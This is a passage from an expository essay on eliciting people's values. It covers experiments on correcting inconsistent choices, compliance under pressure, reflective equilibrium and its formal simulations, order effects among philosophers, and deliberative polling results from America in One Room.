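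The comparison with the opposite rules is the best evidence for their reading. If participants had just wanted to obey whatever rule was on the screen, they should have changed their choices about as often for the opposite rules as for the sensible ones. But the result varied a lot between rules. When people had broken the independence rule, they changed their choices in 34% of cases, dropped the rule in 16% and left the conflict alone in 47%.

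Independence also did worse in a follow-up with 500 people online. Participants changed their choices to fit it in 31% of conflicts and dropped it in 24%, compared with 31% and 22% for its opposite. People who had selected the opposite rule were as willing to change their choices to fit a bad rule as others were to fit a good one. Many of them probably hadn't understood the rule, since people who selected it did worse on questions about the instructions. But a person who changes her choices to fit a rule she doesn't understand has not discovered what she wanted.

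Participants who scored below average on a set of tricky reasoning problems were about twice as likely to change their choices to fit independence as to drop it (36% against 17%). Those who scored above average were about equally likely to do either (27% and 30%). If people revised their choices because they saw the logic, the better reasoners should have done so more often. One participant in this follow-up wrote that the inconsistent choices were "the ones that troubled me most to choose" and that the rule had settled them. She seems to have used the rule to construct a preference where she didn't have a clear one. That may be sensible, but in that case her first choice was not exactly a mistake.

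The two approaches may disagree about independence partly because one explains the rule in the abstract and the other argues about particular gambles. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) describes both as involving some sort of "education" or "preaching". In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (2020), Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball break the rules of expected utility into steps small enough to seem self-evident, then also let people reconsider inconsistent choices. Small steps make a rule easier to understand, but Socrates also used them to get Polus to agree to things he might have rejected if he had seen where they led.

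### Rokeach's self-confrontation studies

The psychologist Milton Rokeach applied the method to moral values. In the late 1960s, he had students at Michigan State University rank 18 values in order of importance. He then showed some of them the average ranking from earlier students, who had put freedom first and equality eleventh, and commented that students seemed to care more about their own freedom than about other people's. He also showed them that supporters of civil rights demonstrations ranked equality higher than opponents did, and invited them to compare these findings with their own answers. A control group ranked the values without seeing the findings or hearing his comments.

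The session took less than an hour, but students who had been through it still ranked equality higher more than a year later. They also behaved differently. Some months after the session, both groups received a letter inviting them to join the NAACP, the civil rights organization. The letter didn't mention the experiment. More than twice as many students responded from the self-confrontation group as from the control group.

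Rokeach's explanation was that people want to think of themselves as moral and competent. A student who thinks of herself as fair but finds that she ranked equality near the bottom becomes dissatisfied with herself and changes the ranking. On this account, the method can't push values in any direction, because people change their values only when doing so lets them think better of themselves.

Politeness is unlikely to explain the NAACP result, since nobody was watching. But Rokeach showed the students more than a contradiction. They learned what other students thought, heard a professor criticize it, and saw that low rankings of equality went with opposing civil rights, any of which could have influenced them. And the comments consistently favored equality. A researcher could have told other students that people who rank equality highly care too little about individual freedom, then checked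 whether those students ranked freedom higher and kept it there. Without that comparison, the results show that a value can change for a long time, which we would also expect if Rokeach had taught the students a new one.

Rokeach found larger changes among students who said they were dissatisfied with their rankings. This fits his theory, but the comparison groups students by how they reacted, and the dissatisfied ones may already have been leaning toward equality. In 1979 he and his colleagues used the method in a half-hour television program broadcast in Washington State. They reported that people who watched it without interruption later gave more money to related causes. But people who sit through a program about values may be more generous to begin with, so the student experiments are stronger evidence.

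### Correcting patients who failed a check

More recently, *Guidance or Misdirection* (Genie, Reed and Ozdemir, 2026) tested whether pointing out an apparent mistake improves people's later answers. It analyzed a survey experiment in which 626 Americans with heart failure chose between two implantable devices and no device. One training question offered two devices that had risks and no benefits. The researchers expected everyone to refuse both, but 340 people (54%) picked one.

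The survey showed a random half of these 340 people a message saying that the device would not improve their daily activities and could cause death or complications. Those who saw it could then answer again, and 71% still chose a device. The other 170 went on without seeing a message. Everyone then answered eight more questions, in which the devices did have benefits.

In those questions, 73% of the people who had seen the message refused both devices at least once, compared with 58% of the others. In the statistical model, the average chance of refusing was 18% with the message and 10% without it. The choices of people who had seen the message were also about 25% less consistent, meaning a single set of priorities predicted them less well. The researchers had expected the message to make choices more consistent.

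This result counts against the view that a correction helps people express what they already wanted, because a message about a useless device made people more reluctant to accept useful ones. Genie and colleagues suggest that some patients began to second-guess themselves. In the model, about 63% of patients were no more or less consistent after the message, 21% became much less consistent, and 16%, who were skeptical of devices from the start, became more consistent.

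The patients may not have contradicted themselves. A patient might choose the device because they assume a doctor wouldn't offer a useless one, or because they prefer doing something to doing nothing. That choice is a mistake only if the features listed in the survey are all that matters, and the patients had not necessarily accepted that.

When the researchers tried out the survey in six interviews, three people chose a device. When the interviewer asked about that choice, all three said they had made a mistake. When the challenge appeared on a screen instead, only 29% changed their answer. Three people are far too few to prove anything, and talking to someone may have helped them understand the question. But it is also harder to disagree with an interviewer than to click past a message.

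### When people just go along

Pointing out a contradiction implies that the other person has made a mistake. The person being questioned may change their answer to end an awkward conversation or to look reasonable, without having learned anything about what they want. Psychologists call this *compliance*.

The forensic psychologist Gisli Gudjonsson developed a way to measure how people respond to this kind of pressure because he was worried about false confessions. In his suggestibility scale, published in 1984, an examiner reads a short story aloud and then asks 20 questions about it, 15 of them misleading. However well the person did, the examiner then says firmly that they made a number of errors and must answer again more accurately, without saying which answers were wrong. One part of the person's score, called *Shift*, is the number of answers they change. In Gudjonsson's samples from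 the general public, people changed about three on average.

Gudjonsson's scale is useful here because the story doesn't change between the two rounds and the examiner gives no reason to prefer one answer over another. But the score can rise for reasons other than giving in. Some people search their memories again and correct a real error, and others would have changed a few answers on any second attempt. Gudjonsson also distinguished suggestible people, who come to believe the new answer, from compliant people, who go along with it while privately disagreeing. He wrote a separate questionnaire to measure compliance.

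Most people probably defend their morals more firmly than their memory of where a robbery in a story took place. But on a question the woman has never considered, she may have little more to rely on than Gudjonsson's participants do. Her "You're right, I hadn't thought of that" isn't proof of insight, because some people would say the same to an examiner who had told them nothing.

### Using "Are you sure?" as a comparison

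Researchers can test whether people change their answers because of pressure or insight by comparing the contradiction with a challenge that gives no reason to change. They randomly assign people to three groups. An interviewer asks the first group the original question again without comment. The interviewer asks the second group, "Are you sure? You can change your answer if you like," and shows the third group two of their answers that conflict, giving them the same chance to change either.

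In an invented example, 10% of people change their answer when they hear the question again, 22% change it after being asked "Are you sure?", and 37% change it after seeing the contradiction. Ordinary wavering accounts for 10 points, the hint that something is wrong adds 12, and seeing the contradiction adds 15. A researcher who only showed people the contradiction would have counted all 37% as correcting a mistake.

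Neither main experiment included this comparison. Nielsen and Rehbeck chose not to let people revise choices that broke no rule, because they expected so many chances to revise would tire participants. The heart patients who saw no message never got a second try at the question they had failed, so nobody knows how many of the 29% would have changed their answer if they had seen the question again without a message.

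Some of the extra 15 points could still be due to pressure, because being caught in a contradiction is more embarrassing than hearing "Are you sure?" A fourth group could help test this. The interviewer would tell these people that two of their answers conflict when they don't, and explain the deception afterward. Anyone who revises an answer to remove the supposed conflict is responding to the accusation. People who have understood the claim should object to it.

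An interviewer with only one person to question can at least reduce the pressure. He can write the woman's conflicting statements side by side on a card and leave the room while she marks which she would change. The options should include keeping both, since more than a third of the conflicts in Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory experiment ended that way. She may decide that honesty and patients' wishes both matter and that she has no general rule for choosing between them. Philosophers who seek reflective equilibrium would want her to keep working on it, but he should record that as her answer for now instead of asking again until she picks a side.

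## Adjusting principles and judgments until they agree: reflective equilibrium

An interviewer who points out a contradiction can leave the woman to resolve it however she likes. In a more ambitious procedure from philosophy, she would go through all her judgments about what doctors should tell patients, look for general principles behind them, and revise both judgments and principles until they agree. Philosophers call that end state *reflective equilibrium*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes the procedure as the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. It should appeal to anyone who elicits values, because the person decides for herself which side of a conflict to give up.

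### How the method works

As Beisbart and Brun (2024) recount in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, Nelson Goodman first proposed the method to explain how anyone can justify a rule of inference. His answer, published in 1955, was that people give up a rule if it leads to an inference they can't accept, and give up an inference if it breaks a rule they won't change. John Rawls had outlined a procedure for ethics in 1951 that tested principles against the judgments of competent, impartial people. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he gave the method its name, and Norman Daniels developed it further in 1979. It goes roughly like this:

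1. Collect your *considered judgments*. For Rawls, these are judgments you make confidently, when you know the facts, are not frightened or upset, and have nothing to gain or lose.
2. Propose principles that would account for them.
3. Where a principle conflicts with a judgment, revise whichever you hold less firmly.
4. Consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and any theories about other matters, such as psychology or economics, that bear on the choice.
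5. Repeat until nothing needs changing.

Someone reaches a *narrow* reflective equilibrium when she finds principles that fit her initial judgments, with only minor corrections. To reach a *wide* one, she also has to consider rival principles and background theories, and be willing to change any judgment because of them. Rawls doubted that anyone could fully reach wide equilibrium, since it would mean considering every plausible principle and every relevant argument.

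Daniels added that a background theory needs independent support. Suppose the woman uses a theory of freedom to defend the principle that patients should decide what they hear, but accepts that theory only because of how she feels about the frightened old man. She has then counted that feeling twice. Evidence about whether patients who refuse bad news later regret it would be a better test, because it doesn't depend on how she feels about him.

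Not everyone agrees that hesitant judgments should be excluded. Someone with far-right views may feel drawn toward equality without being confident about it. If she sets that feeling aside at the start, she will never learn whether a good principle would have supported it. But confidence does seem to be informative. In the 2018 choice blindness experiments, people had been more confident in the answers they later corrected than in those they let someone alter.

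### Three patients in two different orders

Here is an invented example with three patients:

- An old man, who has not spoken to his son for years, begs his doctor not to tell him he is dying.
- A patient whose doctor has told her nothing would spend her last months differently if she knew.
- A man who has said he wants no bad news is about to put his savings into a house he won't live to move into.

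Suppose the interviewer begins with the old man and the uninformed patient.

In the first round, the woman is sure that the doctor should spare the old man and tell the uninformed patient. She proposes that doctors should tell patients whatever they would want to know, which fits both cases.

In the second round, the interviewer brings up the house buyer. Her first reaction is that the doctor should warn him, but her principle implies otherwise. She is less sure of this reaction than of the principle, which has just explained two firm judgments, so she gives the reaction up, reasoning that it's his money and he has said what he wants.

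In round three, she considers a rival principle, that doctors should tell patients whatever they need to know for the big decisions they still face. It would explain her first reaction to the house buyer, but it would also require doctors to force the news on the old man, so she rejects it. She looks into whether patients who refuse bad news come to regret it and finds nothing that changes her mind. Her judgments and her principle now agree, and she lowers her rating of "Doctors should always tell dying patients the truth" from 6 to 3.

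If the interviewer had begun with the house buyer and the uninformed patient, she would have been sure that the doctor should tell both. The natural principle would then have been the one about decisions. When the old man came up in round two, she would have wanted to spare him, but he has a son to make peace with, and she might have attributed her reluctance to pity. In round three she would have considered the principle about what patients want to know, and rejected it because following it would let the house buyer throw away his savings. Her judgments and her principle would again agree, and her rating would still be about 6.

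In both interviews she considers the same patients and the same two principles, and always revises whatever she holds less firmly. But how firmly she holds a judgment depends on whether she has already based a principle on it. Rawls accepted that a person may have no unique equilibrium, and that the judgments she starts from or the "course of reflection itself" may affect where she ends up.

### Three things an equilibrium might provide

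Whether it matters that the woman could have reached different views depends on what she and the interviewer want from the method. Rawls sometimes presented it as a way of describing a person's moral sense, much as a grammar describes a speaker's sense of which sentences are correct. He also called it "a kind of psychology". This use of the method requires a preference that existed beforehand, because a description can only be accurate if there was something to describe. It also fits narrow equilibrium better than wide, because the arguments a person considers in wide equilibrium may change her moral sense, and the result would then not describe the one she started with.

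Other philosophers use the method to justify moral beliefs. On the most common interpretation, a belief gains support from fitting with everything else the person thinks, including theories unrelated to the case at hand. The woman could be justified in a view she formed this afternoon, so justification doesn't require an earlier preference. Michael DePaul even allows for moral conversion, in which someone ends up with views that have little connection to her original ones. Catherine Elgin thinks initial judgments should keep some priority, because otherwise people could make their beliefs agree just by ignoring whatever didn't fit.

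The method could also be a form of self-authorship, in which a person decides what to stand for. She then has no earlier answer to get wrong, although she can still misunderstand the facts or miss what a principle implies. On this view, she must make the decisions herself, and she may doubt that she did if she learns that the interviewer chose the order of the cases.

### A formal model

Nobody can measure how far the result depends on the starting point without a more exact version of the method. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, supplied one that a computer can run. They represent a topic as a fixed list of sentences and their negations, along with arguments that determine which sentences imply which others. A person's *commitments* are the sentences she accepts. Her *theory* is a consistent set of sentences that serve as principles. Three measures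 determine how good a combination of commitments and theory is:

- *Account* is how closely the theory's implications match her commitments. It falls if the theory contradicts a commitment or doesn't imply it, and also if the theory implies something she hasn't accepted.
- *Systematicity* is higher when the theory has fewer principles and they imply more sentences.
- *Faithfulness* is how far she has kept her initial commitments. It falls when she drops or denies one of them, but adding new ones costs nothing.

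The overall score is a weighted sum:

score = *a* × account + *s* × systematicity + *f* × faithfulness, where *a* + *s* + *f* = 1

The computer finds the theory that scores best with the current commitments, then the commitments that score best with that theory, and repeats this until neither changes. The score never falls and the number of combinations is finite, so the process always stops. Beisbart and his colleagues call the result a "full" equilibrium when it has the highest possible score and the theory implies every commitment and nothing else.

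One of their examples has two competing principles, 1 and 2. Principle 1 implies judgments 3, 4 and 5 and rules out judgment 6. Principle 2 implies 5, 6 and 7 and rules out 4. A person starts out accepting judgments 3 to 7 and neither principle. With weights of 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness, two results tie for the highest score:

| | Accepts | Now denies | Has dropped |
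|---|---|---|---|
| Ends with principle 1 | 3, 4, 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Ends with principle 2 | 5, 6, 7 | 4 | 3 |

The person starts with the same commitments in both rows, and the computer's random tie-breaking determines which row she ends up in. One of her five starting judgments can also determine the outcome. If she had started by denying judgment 6 instead of accepting it, principle 1 would have been the only winner.

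The dropped judgments are more worrying for anyone who elicits values. Principle 2 doesn't contradict judgment 3. In the run that Beisbart and colleagues describe step by step, the theory at first includes judgment 3 as a principle. The computer removes that principle because a theory with one principle is simpler, then removes judgment 3 from the commitments because the theory no longer implies it. A person who reasoned this way would give up something she valued to make her principles simpler.

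She would be more likely to keep it if faithfulness had a higher weight. Faithfulness is the only one of the three measures that ties the result to what the person thought beforehand, and it has the smallest weight in this example. Beisbart and colleagues leave open whether the method fixes the weights, they vary with the topic, or each person may choose her own. But they point out that no one can assess the old complaint that reflective equilibrium is too conservative until someone chooses the weights.

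### What the simulations found

Starting from 500 random sets of commitments on this topic, the process reached the highest possible score 95% of the time, and 75% of those results were full equilibria. With the original examples and 500 random variations of the weights, the figures were 88% and 65%. The step-by-step procedure is fairly good at finding a best combination, but these results don't show whether a different route or a slightly different start would have led to a different one.

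Later simulations with the same model used 13,000 randomly generated topics, each with seven sentences and two random sets of initial commitments. About half of the 26,000 starting points led to at least one full equilibrium, and 77% of those led to exactly one. In the other 23%, the same person with the same weights could have reached different equilibria, depending only on how ties were broken.

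Different starting points usually led to different results. When two starting points on the same topic each had exactly one full equilibrium, it was the same one in 27% of cases. Still, the process brought positions closer together. Only 7% of the pairs of initial commitments were compatible, meaning that someone could hold both sets without contradiction, compared with 31% of the pairs of final ones. Another set of simulations covered only 30 topics but tried every possible starting point on each. On a typical topic, 870 starting points reached a full equilibrium, but they reached only about 22 different ones. The method therefore rules out many positions, but on every topic, each sentence was accepted in at least one equilibrium and denied in another.

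In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (2023), Baumgaertner and Lassiter built a different model and found that a community rarely settles on a small number of equilibria, even when every member reaches one. People with very different worldviews agree today that health, wealth and autonomy are good, but Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* concludes that this agreement supports only a very limited kind of convergence. Disagreement between people needn't concern an interviewer who wants to know what one woman values, but it will matter to anyone who plans to combine her answers with other people's.

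The 77% and the 23% correspond to two kinds of gap in a person's preferences. If her initial commitments lead to only one equilibrium, she has worked out what they imply, which is close to discovering a preference. If they lead to several, something other than those commitments determined which one she reached, and that part of her answer is new. The percentages don't carry over to real people. The model's topic has only seven sentences, while a realistic one could easily have more than a hundred, with many more chances for ties. The model also treats all commitments as equally firm, whereas a person can use differences in firmness to settle conflicts that the computer settles at random.

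### Order effects in professional philosophers

If how firmly people hold a judgment depends on what came before it, as in the example of the three patients, differences in firmness can also mislead them. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman have tested whether this happens to professional philosophers, whose work includes weighing cases against principles.

Many of their questions were versions of the *trolley problem*, in which someone can save five people from a runaway vehicle by causing one person's death. In the switch version, he diverts the vehicle onto a track where it kills one person. In the footbridge version, he pushes someone into its path. Their 2012 study found that people were more likely to judge the two actions equally good or bad if they read the footbridge version first, mainly because reading it first changed their opinion of the switch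 version. The order affected philosophers as much as other academics.

The order of the cases also affected which principles philosophers accepted afterward, including the *doctrine of double effect*, which holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them. In the woman's two interviews, too, the order of the cases changed a judgment, and the judgment changed the principle. The evidence that philosophers' judgments changed their principles is weaker, though, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman themselves call it tentative. The order of action and omission cases had no such effect on philosophers' principles, and among other academics the pattern was reversed.

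Schwitzgebel and Cushman then tested whether philosophers would do better when encouraged to reflect, as they report in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*. The participants were 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all doctorates, and 921 academics with graduate degrees in other subjects. The researchers told a randomly chosen half to consider arguments for and against their first reaction, and how they might respond to other versions of the case or other ways of describing it. These participants also had to wait 15 seconds after reading each case before they could see the question.

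Everyone rated two trolley cases in random order, from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). They then chose between programs for dealing with disasters. In one problem, a disease threatens 800 people. Program A saves 200 of them, while Program B has a 1 in 4 chance of saving all 800 and a 3 in 4 chance of saving nobody. Other participants read about the same programs, described by how many people would die. The wording doesn't change the outcomes, and both programs save 200 people on average, but people tend to choose the safe program when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths.

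Order and wording both substantially affected philosophers' answers, at least as much as they affected other academics'. The effects were no smaller among those who had to stop and reflect, those who already knew the trolley problem or the research on wording, those who said they had held a stable opinion before the study, or those who considered themselves experts on these issues.

Fifteen seconds is too short to reach reflective equilibrium, which could take months. But many of these philosophers had been thinking about trolley problems for years, and those who thought they had settled the question were just as easy to influence. Defenders of the method reply that knowledge of order effects can itself serve as background theory, so someone who has it can compensate. The experts on wording presumably had that knowledge and were influenced anyway. To compensate, people probably need to change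 their procedure, such as by going through the cases again in a different order.

### Prejudices that agree with each other

Even someone immune to order effects could end up with a consistent set of prejudices. Richard Brandt objected in 1979 that nobody had given a reason to think that holding a moral belief strongly is evidence that it is credible. If it isn't, bringing such beliefs into agreement may only produce a coherent fiction.

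Peter Singer made a more specific complaint in 2005. Most people think it is wrong to push someone off the footbridge but acceptable to use the switch, and brain scans show more activity in areas associated with emotion when people consider pushing. Singer argues that we evolved a strong reaction only to pushing because our ancestors could kill each other that way but not by flipping switches. He sees no moral significance in that difference and concludes that reflective equilibrium relies too heavily on such judgments.

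The usual reply is that Singer's explanation can become part of a wide equilibrium. Someone who finds it convincing can revise her judgment about pushing. Singer thinks this makes the method "close to vacuous", because it can absorb any criticism. T. M. Scanlon largely agrees, but points out that the method still rules out declaring, before reflection begins, that one type of judgment is beyond question or doesn't count.

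An interviewer who wants to know what the woman values, rather than what is right, has less reason to worry about prejudice, because an accurate record of her values would include any prejudice she has. If he screened out the judgments he considered disreputable, he would be recording his own morals. The studies of the "true self" suggest that this temptation is common.

The quality of a person's starting judgments still matters. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath argued in *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010) that coherence can't make up for a bad starting point. Someone might be calm, well informed and completely confident that killing at random is morally required, and could then build a consistent theory around that conviction. Defenders answer that a scientist with an unshakable belief in creationism can also follow scientific procedure and reach absurd conclusions. They add that any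 test for screening out bad judgments beforehand would rest on moral and philosophical assumptions that people ought to examine during reflection.

The starting judgments may also be partly accidental. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study, 14% of ratings of moral dilemmas crossed the midpoint within about a week without any challenge. If a person starts with five judgments, and each independently has a 14% chance of crossing, the chance that at least one has crossed a week later is 1 − 0.86⁵, or about 53%. In the formal model, one reversed judgment out of five was enough to decide between two principles. Using only confident judgments should reduce the risk. An interviewer can also collect the judgments twice, a week apart, and begin with the ones that haven't changed.

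### Many idealized selves

Some philosophers hold that what is valuable for a person is whatever she would value after ideal reflection, with all the relevant information and no confusion. If they are right, the woman can discover her real values by working out what this idealized self would want, even if she has never wanted it. Joe Carlsmith is sympathetic to this view, but in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) he argues that it doesn't give people the authoritative standard they hope for, because a person may have many idealized selves, and they may disagree.

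He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to her. Her idealized self is an egoist who is grateful for the insight if it has read the book, and an altruist who thinks the book brainwashes people if it hasn't. Telling her to acquire all the facts doesn't clearly settle the matter, since the order in which she learns them may affect what she ends up valuing.

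Carlsmith finds problems with each way of deciding which kind of reflection counts. The facts about the world don't determine how to balance a simple theory against a stubborn intuition (in the formal model, how to weight systematicity and faithfulness). A person's current attitudes might settle it, but she may be torn about how to reflect, and she could be wrong about the method she prefers. Letting her idealized self decide is circular, like using the best voting system to choose a voting system. Brainwashing would pass that test too, because people who have been through it may well approve of it.

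One response is to hope that all reasonable kinds of reflection lead to the same place. The simulations offer limited support for this, since thousands of starting points led to far fewer equilibria but seldom to just one. Another response is to accept some indeterminacy and give weight to whatever most of a person's idealized selves agree on, such as not devoting themselves to eating bricks. Carlsmith concludes that a person can consult these imagined selves, but that she must decide how much authority to give them and create herself partly by choosing.

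Someone who has to act on the woman's answer can't find out what her idealized selves would conclude, but he can check whether she gives the same answer when the cases come in a different order. With many participants, he can randomly assign half to start with the old man and half with the house buyer, then compare the principles they reach. With only one, he can take her through the cases again in the opposite order a few weeks later. If she reaches the same principle both times, it probably doesn't depend on which patient came first, although it may still depend on which patients he chose.

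If she reaches different principles, the interviewer can borrow Scanlon's suggestion that two people who disagree should trace their reasoning back to where it diverged and ask whose decision was better at that point. The woman would find that she let the house buyer have his way in one interview and overrode the old man in the other. She may now see that one of those decisions was a mistake. If both still seem reasonable to her, he should record that she would tell the uninformed patient either way and has no settled view about patients who ask not to know. She doesn't need a principle that covers all three cases. Some philosophers think people can reach equilibrium among their judgments alone, and a principle she adopted only to complete the exercise might be the least authentic part of her answer.

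## Informing people and letting them discuss: deliberative polling

When an interviewer takes the woman through her judgments about dying patients, he decides which patients she thinks about. In a *deliberative poll*, she might instead read opposing arguments, question experts, and spend a weekend talking to strangers, some of whom may have nursed a dying parent. The poll surveys a random sample of people before and after they learn about an issue and discuss it.

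The political scientist James Fishkin came up with the method in 1988. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, organizers have used it more than 150 times in over 50 countries and jurisdictions. Fishkin owns the trademark and has directed or advised all of these polls, so much of the evidence comes from people with a stake in the method.

### How a deliberative poll works

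Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, describe the procedure:

1. An advisory committee whose members hold different views checks a briefing document for accuracy and balance. The document gives arguments for and against each proposal.
2. Pollsters recruit a random sample, and everyone answers a questionnaire before seeing any of the material.
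3. The participants meet, usually for a long weekend. Organizers assign them at random to small groups, each with a moderator trained not to hint at their own views.
4. Each group discusses the proposals and agrees on questions for a panel of experts who disagree with one another.
5. Participants answer the original questionnaire again in private. They never vote, and nobody asks them to reach a consensus.
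6. Where possible, a control group answers both questionnaires without reading the briefing or joining the discussions.

An ordinary poll estimates what people think now, while Fishkin's method is meant to estimate what they would think if they had considered the issue under good conditions. If support for a policy rises from 40% to 60%, he is claiming that 60% of the public would favor it under those conditions, not that 60% favored it all along. Some participants may have discovered what they already wanted, while others may have formed their first opinion on the subject during the event, and his claim could be true in either case.

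Deliberative polling assumes that good conditions would lead to one answer. But two equally balanced briefings might lead the same public to different conclusions, much as idealized versions of one person might disagree depending on what they had read. Nobody can observe what people would think with unlimited time and information, so the case for the method has to rest on how people's answers change and what could have changed them.

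### America in One Room

In September 2019, 523 registered voters from around the United States spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy at an event called America in One Room. Before and after the event, they rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favor). Presidential candidates were promoting some of these proposals, but the briefing left out which party or candidate had proposed each one. A control group of 844 voters answered the same questions over about the same period.

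Fishkin and colleagues concentrated on the 26 proposals that divided the parties most. On each, at least 15% of Republicans had chosen one extreme of the rating scale and at least 15% of Democrats had chosen the other. In each party, most members who took a side were also on the same side as the members who chose the extreme. The table shows average ratings for six of the 26.

| Proposal | Republicans, before → after | Democrats, before → after |
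|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 7.05 → 4.72 | 3.30 → 2.39 |
| Keep protecting people whose parents brought them to the US illegally as children | 4.64 → 6.11 | 8.74 → 9.25 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 4.24 → 6.15 | 7.16 → 8.56 |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | 3.26 → 2.57 | 8.31 → 6.34 |
| Give every newborn a government-funded bond | 2.68 → 1.35 | 6.82 → 3.51 |
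| Commit to a Green New Deal | 3.50 → 2.96 | 8.10 → 7.94 |

Some of these changes were very large for one weekend. Democrats' support for the bond for newborns fell from 62% to 21%. Republicans' support for requiring undocumented immigrants to leave the country before applying to return legally fell from 79% to 40%. The two parties' averages moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals. By the researchers' count, they came significantly closer on 20 compared with the control group, whose answers hardly changed.

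The average Republican and the average Democrat usually moved in the same direction rather than meeting in the middle. They did so in all six rows of the table and on 19 of the 26 proposals, although some of those movements were tiny. The gap usually narrowed because the party that was further from the eventual answer moved more.

This looks a lot like the common shift that the discovery view predicts, since people who began on opposite sides changed their answers in the same direction. But everyone used the same briefing, so a slant in it could have produced the same pattern. The slant would have to differ by topic, though, because the sample moved left on immigration and foreign policy and right on the economy.

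Fishkin and colleagues also report that the people with the most extreme opinions moderated on all 26 proposals. Some moderation would be expected even without deliberation, because someone who starts at 0 or 10 can only stay put or move inward, and regression to the mean will move some of them inward. The stronger evidence is that participants who had given extreme ratings moved inward significantly more than controls who had done the same.

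### Ten months later

The researchers surveyed both groups again in July 2020 and shortly before the presidential election. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, averaged each person's answers on the 26 proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). On immigration, the participants' average fell from 4.34 to 3.17 over the weekend but was back up to 4.01 ten months later. On the economy, it rose from 4.26 to 4.79, then fell to 4.34. Across all the issues, the researchers concluded that the lasting effect on policy views appeared to disappear once they accounted for changes in the control group.

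They don't think this matters for public consultation. They say a deliberative poll is meant to find out what people conclude while the issues are fresh. Afterward, memories fade and people go back to their usual friends and news sources, in this case during an unusually bitter campaign. Their view is reasonable if a government wants advice about a trade agreement, just as a jury's verdict still stands a year later when the jurors have forgotten the evidence.

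This result is more awkward for anyone who wants to know what the participants value. Whether the weekend helped people find out what they wanted or gave them new preferences, for most of them the effect was gone by July. Researchers could investigate by having participants reread the briefing after ten months and rate the proposals again. If they returned to their post-weekend answers, they had probably forgotten the arguments rather than rejected them, though a slanted briefing could produce the same result.

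Other effects did last. Participants were more likely than the control group to say they were following the campaign closely and that their political opinions were worth listening to. Ten months after the event, they were also better at naming the parties that controlled the House and the Senate. They had shown no such improvement when the weekend ended, so they seem to have learned this on their own later.

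The most striking difference was in how people planned to vote. In October 2020, 59.5% of participants intended to vote for Joe Biden and 31.3% for Donald Trump, a gap of 28 points. In the control group the gap was 4 points. We can't credit the weekend with the whole difference, because the groups differed before it began. The share of Republicans was 5 percentage points lower among participants, and their average policy score was 0.33 points more liberal than the control group's, which is more than the 0.27 points by which the weekend moved them.

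To allow for this, Fishkin and colleagues used the control group to build a formula that predicted a person's vote from their initial characteristics and opinions, then applied it to the participants. It predicted most of their votes accurately. The exceptions were mainly people with initial scores between 3 and 5, who were more likely to favor Biden than the formula predicted. So the weekend may well have changed some votes, but probably far fewer than the raw gap suggests. The researchers estimated that the shifts in policy opinions added about 2 percentage points to Biden's support.

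The effect on turnout is also smaller than it first appears. About 91% of participants named Biden or Trump as their choice, compared with about 86% of controls, but the gap arose because more of the controls didn't know or wouldn't say. The share who said they wouldn't vote or would choose someone else was about 5% in both groups.

### Opinions that partly wear off

Changes in policy views lasted better in a later poll, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room* poll on democratic reform. More than 500 people deliberated by video about how Americans run elections, and the organizers surveyed them again about three months afterward. The figures below come from that follow-up, and the last column shows how much of the initial change remained.

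| Position | Before | Just after | Three months later | Change remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore voting rights to people with felony convictions when they leave prison | 50% | 65% | 58% | 53% |
| Oppose letting party representatives challenge voters' eligibility at the polls or during the count | 49% | 72% | 59% | 43% |
| Use ranked-choice voting in congressional primaries | 44% | 53% | 49% | 56% |
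| Make sure everyone who wants to vote can do so | 75% | 92% | 85% | 59% |
| Audit a random sample of ballots after each election | 57% | 64% | 64% | 100% |
| Make each state's chief election official nonpartisan | 49% | 54% | 54% | 100% |

The lab concludes that the changes "largely persist", but only about half of the change in opinion on restoring felons' voting rights did. The summary also includes only policy changes that were still statistically significant after three months, compared with the control group, so we can't use it to tell how often opinions went all the way back to where they began.

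Support for restoring voting rights rose by 15 points to 65%, then fell by 7 to 58%, but only individual answers can show how many people changed their minds. Perhaps 8 people in every 100 changed their minds for good and 7 changed them back. Support would also have fallen to 58% if 20 of the 65 supporters in every 100 people had dropped away and 13 former opponents or undecided people had replaced them.

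The 7 points that faded could still have been genuine, since people may have forgotten a good argument or heard only the other side for three months. Nor do the 8 points that remained necessarily reflect preferences people already had, because created preferences can also last. The follow-up does rule out the simplest form of politeness, in which people say what they think the organizers want to hear and drop it as soon as they get home.

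It is hard to say why opinions lasted longer here than after the Dallas weekend. The interval was three months instead of ten and didn't end with a presidential election. People may also have had weaker views about ballot audits than about immigration, and heard less afterward that would change their minds back. One result was similar in both polls. In the later one, the share of people who thought their political opinions were worth listening to rose from 65% to 75% and was still 74% after three months, so this confidence lasted better than most of the opinions did.

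### Moving together or trading places

So far, all these figures describe groups. A group's average and spread can look exactly the same after two very different discussions, as in this invented example with four people:

| Person | Before | After discussion 1 | After discussion 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| Ben | 4 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Carla | 6 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Dev | 8 | 6.5 | 4.5 |

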